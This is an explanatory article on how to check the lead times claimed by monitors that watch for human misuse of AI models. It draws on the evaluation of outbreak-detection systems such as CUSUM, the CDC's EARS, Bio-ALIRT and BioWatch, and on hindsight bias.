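# How to validate the lead time claimed by AI misuse early warning systems

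## What a claimed lead time says, and how hindsight can imitate it

A misuse monitor is any system, automatic or human, that watches how people use an AI model for signs that someone intends harm. Companies that sell access to large AI models run such monitors mainly to enforce their own rules. Usually, classifiers (small programs that score conversations for risk) flag suspicious accounts, and investigators read what those accounts wrote and decide whether to ban them. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), this monitoring can help a company find people who want to misuse the system and vulnerable people whom it may harm psychologically.

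Companies, officials and journalists also describe these monitors as early warning systems. A typical article, SecurityWeek's *Can AI Early Warning Systems Reboot the Threat Intel Industry?*, argues that firms such as Microsoft, Google and OpenAI can follow hackers before they launch their campaigns by watching attempts to abuse their models. The lead time is the time between the monitor's alarm and the later attack or fraud. To validate it, someone has to check both dates and rule out luck, because a company with millions of users can find something suspicious in its logs before almost any event. Much of the method for validating lead times comes from epidemiologists, who met both difficulties after 2001, when American health departments began to look for outbreaks in pharmacy sales and emergency-room visits.

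### One case and its dates

An invented case illustrates the definitions. A company runs a chat assistant, and its monitor adds up weak signs of misuse over many requests. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a safeguard for business customers that does the same.

On 2 March a new account asks the assistant to imitate a payroll firm's emails. Many honest users make similar requests, and the system only logs this one. Over the next week the account also asks for a copy of the firm's login page and a list of small businesses in one county. On 9 March the account's requests together pass the monitor's threshold, and it raises an alarm. An alarm here means a dated statement that a particular account, actor or kind of harm needs attention. On 12 March an analyst reads the conversations, concludes that someone is preparing a fraud, and bans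 the account. On 16 March, once its lawyers have agreed, the company that runs the assistant tells the payroll firm. On 17 March the fraudster, who has finished the preparations with another company's assistant, sends the false emails. The payroll firm warns its clients on 19 March, but a few of them enter their passwords and never read the warning. Money leaves the first client's account on 23 March. The client notices on 2 April and complains to the police, and a newspaper runs the story on 20 April.

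The onset is the moment the harm begins, under a definition fixed before the test. Lead time is the date of a reference event minus the date of the alarm, so it is positive when the alarm came first. The reference event may be the onset, but people also use the first victim's report or an official tally. Usable lead is the lead time minus the days it takes to check the alarm, tell someone and act. In the payroll case those steps took three, four and three days, ten in all.

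| Reference event | Date | Lead time | Usable lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First false email goes out | 17 March | 8 days | −2 days |
| First money leaves an account | 23 March | 14 days | 4 days |
| First victim complains | 2 April | 24 days | 14 days |
| First news story | 20 April | 42 days | 32 days |

All four lead times are correct. The company could truthfully announce six weeks' warning, and a client could answer that the warning came two days too late. The last two rows show long lead times only because they include the time that a victim and a reporter needed to find out, and that extra time doesn't help anyone protect money that has already gone.

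Moving the start of the interval back to 2 March, when the first sign entered the log, gives a still longer lead time of 49 days before the news story. Outbreak workers do not allow this. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 Milestone Dates Reference Guide* (2024), which is for health staff who measure how fast they respond to outbreaks, gives the example of a measles outbreak that runs for three weeks before an analyst picks it up from a newspaper. The date of detection is the day the analyst records the event, even though someone could have added up the cases earlier. By the same rule, the lead time in the payroll case starts on 9 March. The guide counts notification only when word reaches an authority responsible for action. A clinic that sends off a suspected Ebola sample but phones nobody has not yet notified anyone, and neither has a company that quietly bans an account.

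The onset date can change too. According to the guide, investigators often do not know when an outbreak emerged at the time they first detect it, and the date may change as they find earlier cases. Suppose the bank discovers in May that a one-dollar test payment left another client's account on 12 March. The lead time to the first theft drops from 14 days to 3, and the usable lead from 4 days to −7, though the monitor has not changed. This is a good reason to distrust a lead time that a company publishes in the first week after an event.

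Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues, in *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks*, addressed the problem in 2004 by listing ten dated steps, from a person's exposure to the disease to the start of a public-health intervention. They acknowledged that measuring all ten might be impractical in a real outbreak, but argued that measuring the same intervals in the same way each time at least makes it possible to compare systems.

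Usable lead also depends on how long the response takes. A monitor that gives two weeks' notice has a positive lead time but no usable lead if the response takes five weeks. The target in the 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 Digital Toolkit* allows one day to notify an authority and seven more to complete the early response. If responders in the payroll case had met that target, they would have completed the response on 17 March, the day the false emails went out. Some responses take far longer. The World Health Organization (WHO) puts the time from the crossing of an epidemic threshold to the start of a vaccination campaign at 35 days for measles in countries where it is endemic and 27 days for cholera.

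### Detection, warning and forecasting

The 7-1-7 target gives health workers seven days to detect an outbreak after it emerges. An alarm on the sixth day meets the target, though its lead time, counted from the onset, is minus six days. The target makes sense because an outbreak caught in its first week is much easier to stop than one caught in its fifth. But such an alarm detects harm already under way, so "early" means only earlier than usual. Much AI monitoring is of this kind. Anthropic reports that it banned 832 accounts in a year for breaking its rules on cyber misuse, but that count of detected misuse doesn't show whether an attack still lay ahead in any given case.

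Warning before harm begins is a stronger claim than detection, and it can only be measured against a defined onset of harm. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) studied language models that sometimes repeat themselves until they hit a length limit. A crude rule that fires when a response reaches the limit separates faulty responses from healthy ones almost perfectly, but it fires on the last word, too late to prevent anything. A test that measures only how well a monitor separates good cases from bad would rank that rule at the top.

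People also use "early warning" for a forecast that harm in general will rise. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024) uses both "early warning" and "lead time" for discovering dangerous new abilities in AI models, so that defenders can prepare before the abilities become widely known. Google Threat Intelligence Group writes of early indicators that help defenders anticipate the next phase of threats. *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other organisations signed an open letter with a similar warning in August 2026. Such statements may well be right, and some can be checked. According to CyberScoop, the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) expected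 advanced hacking abilities to reach the public within the year. But a forecast like that describes what models will be able to do and identifies no account or victim, so its coming true would not show that a monitor can detect a particular attack in advance.

Evidence for one of these activities is often used to support a claim about another. The SecurityWeek article describes detecting hackers "at the outset of their campaigns" and, a few lines later, tracking them "before they launch malware campaigns". In all its examples, a company noticed hackers using a model, and the article gives no date for any attack that followed.

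### How often the monitor is right

A lead time from one case doesn't show how the monitor performs on others. Suppose the invented company reviews a year in which its monitor checked 2,000 accounts, and that it knows the truth about every one, which a real company could not. Forty belonged to fraudsters and 1,960 were harmless. The monitor raised an alarm on 32 of the fraudsters' accounts and 98 of the harmless ones.

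| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: share of real cases that set off an alarm | 32 of 40 | 80% |
| False-alarm rate: share of harmless cases that set off an alarm | 98 of 1,960 | 5% |
| Predictive value: share of alarms that turn out to be real | 32 of 130 | about 25% |

Three alarms in four were wrong, even though the false-alarm rate was only 5%, because harmless accounts vastly outnumber fraudulent ones. The company can lower the threshold to catch more fraudsters, but this reduces the predictive value, as Buehler and colleagues point out for outbreaks.

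Sensitivity is the hardest of the three to measure because it requires a count of the cases the monitor missed, which has to come from another source. For outbreaks, that source can be laboratory reports and doctors. An AI company has less evidence. It may never learn that a fraud took place or that the fraudster used its model, and SecurityWeek notes that some hackers prefer open models on private servers, where no company can watch them.

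None of the three measures contains a date. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, report that their monitor, which reads a model's internal activity while it works, caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in a test when set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions. These are strong figures for sensitivity at a known false-alarm rate, but they don't measure lead time. An average lead time, however, leaves out the misses. A monitor that caught two of the 40 fraudsters, both a month ahead, and missed the other 38 would have an average lead time of a month. De Negri and colleagues calculate the median lead only over the failures that set off an alarm, so they read it together with the share of failures that the monitor caught.

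### How hindsight produces a lead time

Suppose instead that the monitor in the payroll case never fires. After the newspaper story, the company's investigators go back through the logs, find the request of 2 March, and report that signs of the fraud were visible three weeks before the first theft. Their report is also true, but it is very weak evidence of lead time.

Suppose investigators search the eight weeks before an event for 20 indicators, such as a request for a login page, a burst of activity at night, or a payment card from another country. Each indicator fires by pure chance in 1% of weeks and has no connection with any crime. That gives 20 × 8 = 160 occasions on which one could fire, so the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁶⁰, or about 80%. The investigators would find a "sign" just as often before randomly chosen dates. In 55% of cases the earliest sign will be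 at least four weeks old, and it could be reported as a lead time of that length.

An indicator that the investigators had named beforehand would have fired by chance in those eight weeks only about 8% of the time. The rest of the 80% comes from choosing the indicator after the event. The calculation assumes that the indicators fire independently. Real ones tend to fire together, which lowers the figure, and if all 20 always fired at once it would be 8%. But a company that logs everything has far more than 20 indicators to choose from, and with 100 independent ones the probability exceeds 99.9%.

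The remedy is to run the same search on cases where no harm followed. If the indicators appear as often before quiet dates, or in the accounts of people who never harmed anyone, they give no warning. Looking only at cases that ended in harm is selection on the outcome, and it rules out this comparison. De Negri and colleagues include the comparison in their test by asking how often randomly timed alarms, at the same false-alarm rate, would have come before the failure. This is the chance baseline, and a monitor gives warning only to the extent that it does better than that.

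Intelligence agencies know this problem well. The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* quotes Roberta Wohlstetter on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." It recounts two reports that American officials received in 1998, one of a plot to fly an aircraft full of explosives into a US city and another of Libyans who hoped to crash a plane into the World Trade Center. Both look prophetic after September 2001, but nobody could corroborate either at the time. Richard Clarke, then the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, testified that a warning of a suicide hijacking would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands of threat reports, probably hundreds of thousands.

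Weak signs can still be useful. *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), an Oman Observer essay by a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. It argues that institutions wait for certainty, so the government should convene a weekly council to piece together weak signals about AI and act before the picture is complete. That may be wise for rare disasters, where a false alarm does little harm by comparison. But the more signals the council reviews, the more likely it is that at least one will have fired before a disaster, so a council looking back will nearly always find a warning.

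Knowing the outcome may also change how an investigator reads the evidence. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) describes the best-known experiment on this effect. People read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, and some were told how the event had ended. Most of these endings were false. In all 24 comparisons, people who had been told an ending judged it more likely than people who had not, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The ending also affected which facts they considered relevant. One line in the account of the war said that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Readers told that the British had won rated its relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those told that the Gurkas had won rated it at 4.1. An investigator who knows the outcome may likewise choose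 an indicator because it fits that outcome.

It is still unsettled how dependable the effect is. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful repetition with 890 participants in 2021 and two failures, in 2024 and 2025. But looking back for signs can mislead even without this effect, because an honest, unbiased investigator who searches 20 meaningless indicators after the event still finds a sign four times in five.

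Someone who hears that a monitor gave two weeks' warning can ask the company four questions. Were the two weeks counted back from the first false email, the first theft, the first complaint or the first headline? How many false alarms did the monitor raise, counting the harmless accounts that looked the same? Was the warning recorded on the day, or found in a search of the logs after the newspaper had called? Who chose this case, and how many others could the company have published instead?

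## Measuring how early an outbreak detector fires, from 2001

After the anthrax letters of autumn 2001, epidemiologists had to answer similar questions about their own alarms. According to *Syndromic Surveillance*, in Issues in Science and Technology, a biological attack may stay hidden until people fall ill, and the first patients can look like ordinary flu cases.

Health departments hoped to detect outbreaks earlier with syndromic surveillance, which tracks symptoms and behaviour that come before a diagnosis. Staff collect data on emergency-room complaints, sales of cold remedies or absences from work, and a computer checks each day's numbers for an unusual rise. An earlier alarm would let doctors treat people already exposed, vaccinate others and isolate the sick. In *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance*, Tokars, Burkom and colleagues (2009) also cite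 the risk of natural outbreaks such as SARS and the new supply of computerised health data as motives.

More than 460 practitioners attended a conference on syndromic surveillance in New York in October 2003. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public-health agency, published their papers in a supplement, *Syndromic Surveillance* (2004). But that year Buehler and colleagues, writing for a CDC working group, warned that nobody had yet established whether such systems were useful for early detection. They did not expect syndromic surveillance for terrorism to find single cases or small outbreaks, because the early symptoms are too common.

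### How a CUSUM detector works

The simplest detector fires when one day's count is far above average, but a slowly growing outbreak may never produce such a day. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up smaller excesses. *Outbreak detection and evaluation of a school-based influenza-like-illness syndromic surveillance in Tianjin* gives the usual formula:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (Xₜ − (μ + kσ)) / σ)

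Here Xₜ is today's count, μ is the expected count, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the count normally varies from day to day. The number k sets an allowance, so with k = 1, only the part of a count above μ + σ adds to the sum S. The detector fires when S exceeds 2. The max(0, …) keeps S from going negative. Otherwise, a quiet month would build up a deficit that the next outbreak would have to cancel before the detector could fire.

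If an emergency room normally sees four patients a day with fever and cough, with a standard deviation of two, then k = 1 gives an allowance of six patients a day.

| Day | Patients | Added to the sum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 7 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wednesday | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| Thursday | 8 | +1 | 1 |
| Friday | 7 | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| Saturday | 9 | +1.5 | 3 (alarm) |

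A single day would need more than ten patients to trigger the alarm by itself, and no day had that many. If the outbreak began on Thursday, CUSUM detected it two days later, from three daily counts that would each have looked ordinary.

Many health departments used the three versions of the CDC's Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS), called C1, C2 and C3. Each estimates μ and σ from only seven recent days, so a department can start with almost no history. C1 uses the seven days before today. C2 leaves a two-day gap before today, so that a growing outbreak does not immediately raise the average it is compared with. C3 adds up how far C2's scores exceeded one standard deviation on each of the last three days. Suppose C2 gives scores of 1.5, 1.8 and 2.0 on successive days. C2 does not fire, because it needs a score above 3, but C3 adds 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 to get 2.3, which is over its limit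 of 2. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* points out that most of these methods are ordinary control charts with a moving average, not cumulative sums as the letter C suggests.

### Outbreaks planted in real data

Real records rarely show exactly when an outbreak began, and biological attacks are too rare to test on. *Measuring outbreak-detection performance by using controlled feature set simulations* (2004) describes the method that became standard, which is to add an artificial outbreak of chosen size, shape and length to a background of real daily counts.

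Watkins, Eagleson and colleagues (2009), in *Disease surveillance using a hidden Markov model*, started with 150 days of hepatitis A reports from Western Australia, which contained 31 cases and no known outbreak. Their simulation infected someone at a random household address, let the disease spread to people living nearby, and added the resulting cases to the record. They ran it 100 times for each of four combinations of outbreak size and clustering, and kept the runs that produced at least five cases. They measured time to detection from the day of the second case, when there was first a link between cases to find. They adjusted each algorithm's threshold so that all of them raised false alarms at about the same rate, either one in 20 or one in 100 days without an outbreak.

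Without that last step, the speeds mean very little. Gerbier-Colomban, Potinet-Pagliaroli and Metzger (2014), in *Can epidemic detection systems at the hospital level complement regional surveillance networks*, tested 54 variants of the EARS algorithms on four winters of influenza at a Lyon hospital. One variant flagged every epidemic, on average 58 days before its official start, but it also raised false alarms on 817 of the 1,094 days outside epidemics. An alarm that is on that often will already be on when almost any epidemic starts, and the scoring rules counted it as early. When they required three alarm days in a row instead of one, the same variant went from 58 days early to 20 days late. The variant they judged the best balance was half a day late, with false alarms on about 12% of days outside epidemics.

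A stricter way to exclude lucky alarms is to run each detector twice, with and without the planted outbreak. *Can long-term historical data from electronic medical records improve surveillance for epidemics* does this and counts an alarm as true only if it sounds with the outbreak added and not on the same day in the background data alone.

Planted outbreaks also have weaknesses. Watkins and colleagues assumed that the health department learned of each case on the day symptoms appeared, so their detection delays are shorter than real ones would be. Buehler and colleagues recommend planting outbreaks in historical data, but note that simulations cannot match the variety of real events. Planted fraudsters in a test of an AI misuse monitor would likewise be less varied than real ones.

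### Speed and missed outbreaks

The hidden Markov model in the hepatitis study assumes that each postcode area is, on any day, in one of two unseen states, normal or outbreak, each with its own typical number of cases. It calculates the probability that an area is in the outbreak state from recent counts in that area and its neighbours, using two weeks of counts in the 14-day version. The main alternative was a negative binomial CUSUM, which allows for counts that vary more than chance alone would explain.

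These are the results for 64 small, loosely clustered outbreaks, with false alarms on about one quiet day in 100:

| Algorithm | Outbreaks caught | Mean delay, caught outbreaks only | Mean delay, counting each miss as 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| EARS C2 | 10.9% | 3.0 days | 25.3 days |
| EARS C3 | 26.6% | 4.3 days | 21.7 days |
| Negative binomial CUSUM, 14-day | 75.0% | 5.6 days | 11.2 days |
| Hidden Markov model, 14-day | 93.8% | 7.3 days | 8.6 days |

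The last two columns rank the four algorithms in opposite orders. C2 looks fastest because a mean delay, like an average lead time, leaves out the misses, and C2 missed 57 of the 64 outbreaks. If each miss counts as 28 days, C2's total delay is 7 × 3 + 57 × 28 = 1,617 days, or 25.3 per outbreak. The hidden Markov model missed only four outbreaks, so counting misses barely changes its average.

The 28-day penalty is arbitrary, but with these figures the hidden Markov model beats C2 for any penalty longer than about eight days.

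C2's results at the two false-alarm rates show the problem even more clearly. When Watkins and colleagues allowed a false alarm on one quiet day in 20, C2 caught 86% of the outbreaks with a mean delay of 6.0 days. At the stricter setting, the mean delay fell to 3.0 days, even though raising a threshold can't make any alarm come sooner. The mean fell because C2 no longer caught 48 of the harder outbreaks, so their delays were left out of the average.

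Watkins, Eagleson and colleagues (2008), in *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus*, had found the same thing in real data, using 15 outbreaks of the mosquito-borne disease between 1991 and 2004. They set the false-alarm rate at about one in 200 non-outbreak days. C2 caught eight of the outbreaks, with a median delay of zero days. When they included the seven missed outbreaks, counting each one's full length as its delay, the median rose to 32 days. A negative binomial CUSUM with a 28-day baseline caught all 15, with a median delay of five days.

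C2 also performed poorly outside Western Australia. In *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance*, Jackson, Baer and colleagues (2007) added 310 different outbreaks to real counts from Seattle and fixed the alert rate at one day in 100. Watkins and colleagues cite this study as evidence that aberration detection algorithms, including those in EARS, do not reliably detect outbreaks across a wide range of conditions when alerts have to be rare.

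The simpler detectors can still be the right choice. In the hepatitis study, at one false alarm in 20 quiet days, EARS C3 detected 97% of the small outbreaks. Counting misses, its mean delay was 3.8 days, compared with 5.1 days for the 14-day hidden Markov model. A department with enough staff to check an alarm every three weeks would do better with C3.

### Plotting delay against false alarms

Since the best detector changes with the false-alarm rate, a single delay figure isn't enough to compare detectors. The usual remedy is a graph called the activity monitoring operating characteristic (AMOC) curve, which came from fraud detection. Provost (2001), in *Activity Monitoring*, illustrates the problem with the phone records of a customer who calls from Brooklyn and the Bronx until a run of very short fraudulent calls from Boston begins at 1:45 one morning. The phone company wants to detect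 the fraud after as few of those calls as possible, without cutting off customers who are travelling.

To draw the curve, a tester runs the detector at many thresholds and plots the average delay at each one against the false-alarm rate. In the invented emergency room above, a threshold of 2 gave an alarm two days late and no false alarms. A threshold of 1.2 would have fired on Friday, one day late. A threshold of 0.4 would have fired on Thursday, the day the outbreak began, but also on Tuesday, when nothing was wrong. The better of two detectors has the lower curve at the false-alarm rate a department can tolerate.

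The curves can also show how the choice of input data affects delay. *Epidemic Surveillance Using an Electronic Medical Record* compares eight ways of deciding which patients count as respiratory cases. With the same detector, a list of diagnostic codes adapted to the US veterans' health system gave a shorter delay than a national list at every false-alarm rate.

*A Bayesian approach for detecting a disease that is not being modeled* assigns a delay of zero to a detector that has already raised a false alarm before the outbreak starts. This is fair on a graph of delay against false alarms, where the false alarm also counts on the other axis, but reporting the delay alone would reward the detector for its mistake.

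### The Bio-ALIRT comparison

Buehler and colleagues wrote that a shared data set and a common challenge problem would help compare algorithms. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had already paid for one. *Bio-ALIRT Biosurveillance Detection Algorithm Evaluation*, by Siegrist and Pavlin, describes how five teams ran their detectors in 2003 on 23 months of real clinic visits and prescriptions from five American cities.

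A panel of doctors and epidemiologists, kept apart from the teams, first marked the outbreaks of respiratory and stomach illness in the records. For each outbreak, they set a start date and a date by which they thought health officials would have recognised it. The teams received 14 months of data with two outbreaks labelled, which they used to tune their algorithms, and then nine months without labels. They learned the other dates only after handing in their results. An alarm counted as a detection if it fell between the two dates. The evaluators treated a missed outbreak as infinitely late and took the median delay, because one infinite value would make the mean infinite but barely shift the median.

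In the results below for the eight respiratory outbreaks, day 1 is the best possible score, and the number in brackets is how many outbreaks the algorithm caught.

| Team | One false alert per 2 weeks | Per 4 weeks | Per 6 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon | 1 (8) | 1 (8) | 1 (7) |
| Johns Hopkins and Walter Reed | 1 (8) | 1 (8) | 1 (8) |
| General Dynamics | 1.5 (8) | 2.5 (8) | 3.5 (8) |
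| IBM | 2.5 (8) | 2.5 (8) | 2.5 (8) |
| CDC, using EARS C3 | 3 (7) | 5.5 (6) | 18.5 (5) |

Each row is a piece of an AMOC curve. The first two are flat, while the CDC's rises steeply as false alerts become rarer. A median can hide some misses even when it counts them as infinitely late, because a detector that caught four of seven outbreaks on the first day and missed the other three would still have a median of 1, the best possible. Only the Pittsburgh team caught all seven stomach outbreaks, and only at the loosest setting.

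Siegrist and Pavlin report an average detection advantage of more than 18 days over human investigators. But this figure is the average gap between the panel's start dates and its recognition dates, which the CDC supplement lists for all 15 outbreaks. It is therefore the most that a perfect detector could have gained, and it leaves out the delay of any real algorithm. The recognition dates are also the panel's guesses about when officials would have noticed. Nobody asked the health departments in the five cities when they did notice, or whether they thought there had been an outbreak at all.

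Other parts of the design also favoured the algorithms. The teams had all nine months of test data at once, and only an honour code required them to work through it day by day. Each team could enter up to three algorithms, and the published tables show only the best. Siegrist and Pavlin say that 15 outbreaks were too few to test whether one algorithm was better than another. The comparison is good evidence that a detector can flag a seasonal wave of illness close to its start, but poor evidence for a lead of any particular length.

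### Outbreaks that nobody else noticed

The Bio-ALIRT panel had to identify outbreaks from the same records that the detectors searched, and it ran a simple anomaly detector on them to help. A reference standard made this way will tend to agree with the detectors. The Tianjin schools went further and treated two consecutive C3 alarms as confirmation of an outbreak, so a detector judged by that rule could never be wrong. Buehler and colleagues insist that a statistical rise is a reason to investigate, not proof of an outbreak.

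Checking alarms against an independent source creates the opposite problem. *Automated, Laboratory-based System Using the Internet for Disease Outbreak Detection, the Netherlands* (Widdowson, Bosman and colleagues, 2003) discusses this problem in its plans to evaluate a Dutch system that compares each day's laboratory diagnoses with the numbers expected from the previous five years. If the system is run on old data and its alarms are checked against known outbreaks, a real outbreak that everyone missed counts as a false alarm. The test therefore penalizes a new detector for finding the outbreaks it was built to find. Nobody can calculate the system's true sensitivity either, because nobody knows how many outbreaks went unnoticed.

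The Dutch system went live in January 2002 and in early March signalled a rise in syphilis. Investigators found a sustained outbreak in a large city that had begun the year before. If they had ignored the signal and nobody else had noticed the outbreak, a later evaluation would have counted the correct signal as a false alarm.

The same case shows how easily an alarm can be misdated. The system plots cases by the day of the patient's test, and results can arrive weeks later. On the finished chart, syphilis first crosses the alarm threshold in the second half of December 2001. But the system did not raise the signal that led to the investigation until the ninth week of 2002, so taking the alarm date from the chart would overstate the lead time by about ten weeks.

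Even when everyone agrees that an outbreak took place, its start date may be a matter of judgement. In the Ross River study in Western Australia, two epidemiologists marked the outbreaks on a chart years afterwards. They at first disagreed about two periods of raised illness, in 1992 and 1994, then left both out, so any alarm in those months counted as false. Watkins and colleagues acknowledge that several early alarms probably counted as false because they came before the date the experts had chosen. In the Lyon study, an alarm that began five days before the official start and was still on when the epidemic arrived counted as five days' warning, whereas under the Ross River study's method it would have counted as five false alarms.

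Widdowson and colleagues decided to evaluate their system as it ran. Experts already met every week to discuss possible outbreaks, and at these meetings they would judge each new signal, whether from the algorithm or a doctor's phone call, before anyone knew how it would turn out. This gives a fair count of false alarms and of outbreaks that the algorithm missed but someone else caught. It can't show how many outbreaks only the algorithm would have found, because once the algorithm has raised an alarm, nobody can know whether a doctor would have noticed the same outbreak a week later.

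## What false alarms cost

Any detector will fire earlier if its operator lowers the threshold, so a lead time can't be judged without the false-alarm rate. The almost constant alarms at the Lyon hospital showed this.

Buckeridge, Owens and colleagues (2006) measured this trade-off in *Evaluating Detection of an Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak*. They simulated 3,000 releases of anthrax spores, in three sizes, around Norfolk, Virginia, and added the resulting patients to real records of clinic visits. They then compared a CUSUM detector with ordinary medical diagnosis. Without any surveillance system, a hospital's blood test revealed the simulated attack an average of 3.7 to 4.1 days after the release.

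| | One false alarm every 10 days | One false alarm every 40 days |
|---|---|---|
| Outbreaks detected before the blood test | 51–59% | 19–28% |
| Average time gained | about 1 day | about 8 hours |
| Average time from the largest release to the alarm | 3.1 days | 4.3 days |

The looser setting produces about 27 more false alarms a year, and it detects an attack about 16 hours sooner if one occurs that year. This could still be worthwhile, because a day's delay in treating people exposed to anthrax can mean thousands more deaths. Buckeridge and colleagues think it depends on the response an alarm triggers. One false alarm every ten days may be tolerable if staff can dismiss it easily, but it may be too many if each one sends investigators to several hospitals. They also note that some health departments routinely wait a day for a second alarm before acting, which could cancel the 16-hour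 gain.

### What investigators found in New York

New York City began collecting emergency-room complaints from its hospitals in late 2001. *Three Years of Emergency Department Gastrointestinal Syndromic Surveillance in New York City*, by Balter, Weiss and colleagues, reviewed the 236 signals for vomiting and diarrhoea up to August 2004, about 86 a year.

For each signal, an analyst and a doctor decided whether and how far to investigate. They could check which hospitals had produced the signal, compare it with pharmacy sales, phone emergency-room staff and ask for the next half-day's patient log. If they were still worried, someone read the medical charts. Stool samples would have settled most cases, but the patients had usually gone home. The department sent collection kits to clinics after a citywide signal in February 2004, but the laboratory results arrived more than five weeks later.

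Of the 98 citywide signals, 73 fell within the yearly waves of norovirus and rotavirus, and one rise in diarrhoea after the August 2003 blackout was probably real. Investigators did not link any of the 138 local signals to an outbreak. Over the same period, the department investigated 49 outbreaks of stomach illness that it had heard about in other ways, and the surveillance system detected none of them. In 36 of these, few or no patients went to an emergency room.

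One of the missed outbreaks made 150 children ill at a single school. The hospital that treated many of them did not yet send data to the city, so the department obtained its records and reran the analysis. The system would have found six cases of diarrhoea in the school's postcode, where it expected 0.2. But that cluster would have ranked only 25th among the 138 local signals, and probably nobody would have looked into it. Separate analyses by age group, with vomiting and diarrhoea combined, would have given a much stronger signal, but they would have added 296 signals a year, more than quadrupling the number to check.

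Staff wrote up only 20 of the 236 signals. Some of the local signals may have been real outbreaks that nobody could confirm, because emergency-room charts contain little about what patients ate or whom they met.

### Whether the effort was worth it

The idea of syndromic surveillance came from a 1993 outbreak in Milwaukee, when a parasite in the water supply made more than 400,000 people ill. It later emerged that sales of diarrhoea medicines had more than tripled weeks before health officials knew. *Syndromic Surveillance*, a sceptical article in Issues in Science and Technology, accepts that the logic is appealing but calculates how many false alarms it would produce across a whole country. If each of about 3,000 American counties ran a single detector that gave a false alarm once in a thousand days, about three counties would have a false alarm every day. Real systems each track ten or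 more data series, so there would be more false alarms than this.

The article also argues that the alarm is useful only for a narrow range of attack sizes. In a simulation with one hospital's flu-like cases, nine extra patients over two days, three times the usual number, set off the alarm only about half the time. A much larger attack would be obvious to any doctor on duty. When 55 patients arrive where 50 were expected, investigators have to look at all 55 because nobody can tell which five are the extra ones.

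New York estimated that running its system, including routine follow-up of signals, cost $150,000 a year, which is cheap for a large city. Staff time is harder to price. *Linking public health agencies and hospitals for improved emergency preparedness* reports that epidemiologists placed in North Carolina hospitals spent 46% of their time on surveillance, though this included daily checks of admissions, laboratory results and deaths as well as signals. Many alerts get only a light check. *Evaluation of the ability of standardized supports to improve public health response* describes a Canadian trial in which local agencies looked for an alternative explanation for 8% of alerts, or 24% if they had a standard protocol to follow.

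Defenders reply that the early systems did not give the method a fair trial. A National Academies volume reports that one of them, Kelley, blamed "hasty, opportunistic implementations" and said systems should answer clear and specific questions. *Innovative Uses for Syndromic Surveillance* gives some evidence for this from 2008, when one health department's staff searched emergency-room complaints for named conditions such as measles, botulism and carbon monoxide poisoning. The search picked out 1,813 of 740,320 visits, and 58% were relevant once staff had removed mistakes such as a chicken bone in the throat flagged as chickenpox. That is a far better yield than New York's local signals gave, though a relevant visit is a lower bar than an outbreak.

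New York's data also had unplanned uses. During the 2001 anthrax scare and the 2004 Republican convention, officials could say that the number of people seeking emergency care across the city was not unusual. The department later used the system to follow injuries, flu seasons and the effects of air pollution. These benefits are reasons to keep the data, but they are little evidence that such systems give early warning, which is what governments had paid for.

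### BioWatch

BioWatch is a more expensive case. President George W. Bush announced it in January 2003, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had samplers running in 20 metropolitan areas within 80 days. It later grew to about 600 samplers in more than 30 areas. The samplers draw air through filters, which technicians collect by hand and laboratories test for the DNA of a few dangerous germs. Results take 12 to 36 hours.

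The lead time could be valuable. In CIDRAP News' *Public health officials respond to critique of BioWatch* (2012), David Persse, Houston's public health authority, estimated that a BioWatch detection of anthrax would come about three days before patients began to reach emergency rooms.

From 2003 through 2014 the laboratories declared 149 positive results, according to GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015), a report by the US Congress's auditors. None was linked to an attack or a threat to public health. Most came from harmless relatives of the bacterium that causes tularemia, or rabbit fever. These live in the environment, and before BioWatch scientists had had no reason to look for them. GAO gives the yearly counts:

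| 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 19 | 4 | 9 | 31 | 16 | 20 | 23 | 14 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

*The biodefender that cries wolf* (Los Angeles Times, 2012) gives 56 false alarms through 2008, while GAO's figures add up to 87. Alexander Garza, then DHS's chief medical officer, put the number at 37 in 7 million tests. Part of the gap may be because GAO counts each sampler separately, and one event can set off several, as happened in Houston in October 2003.

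Garza also rejected the term "false alarm", arguing that the samplers had found real organisms, much as a smoke detector responds to burnt toast. This is a fair defence of the laboratory test but a weak defence of a system meant to warn of attacks. An AI company could make the same argument after its misuse monitor flagged a security trainer for writing a fake login page.

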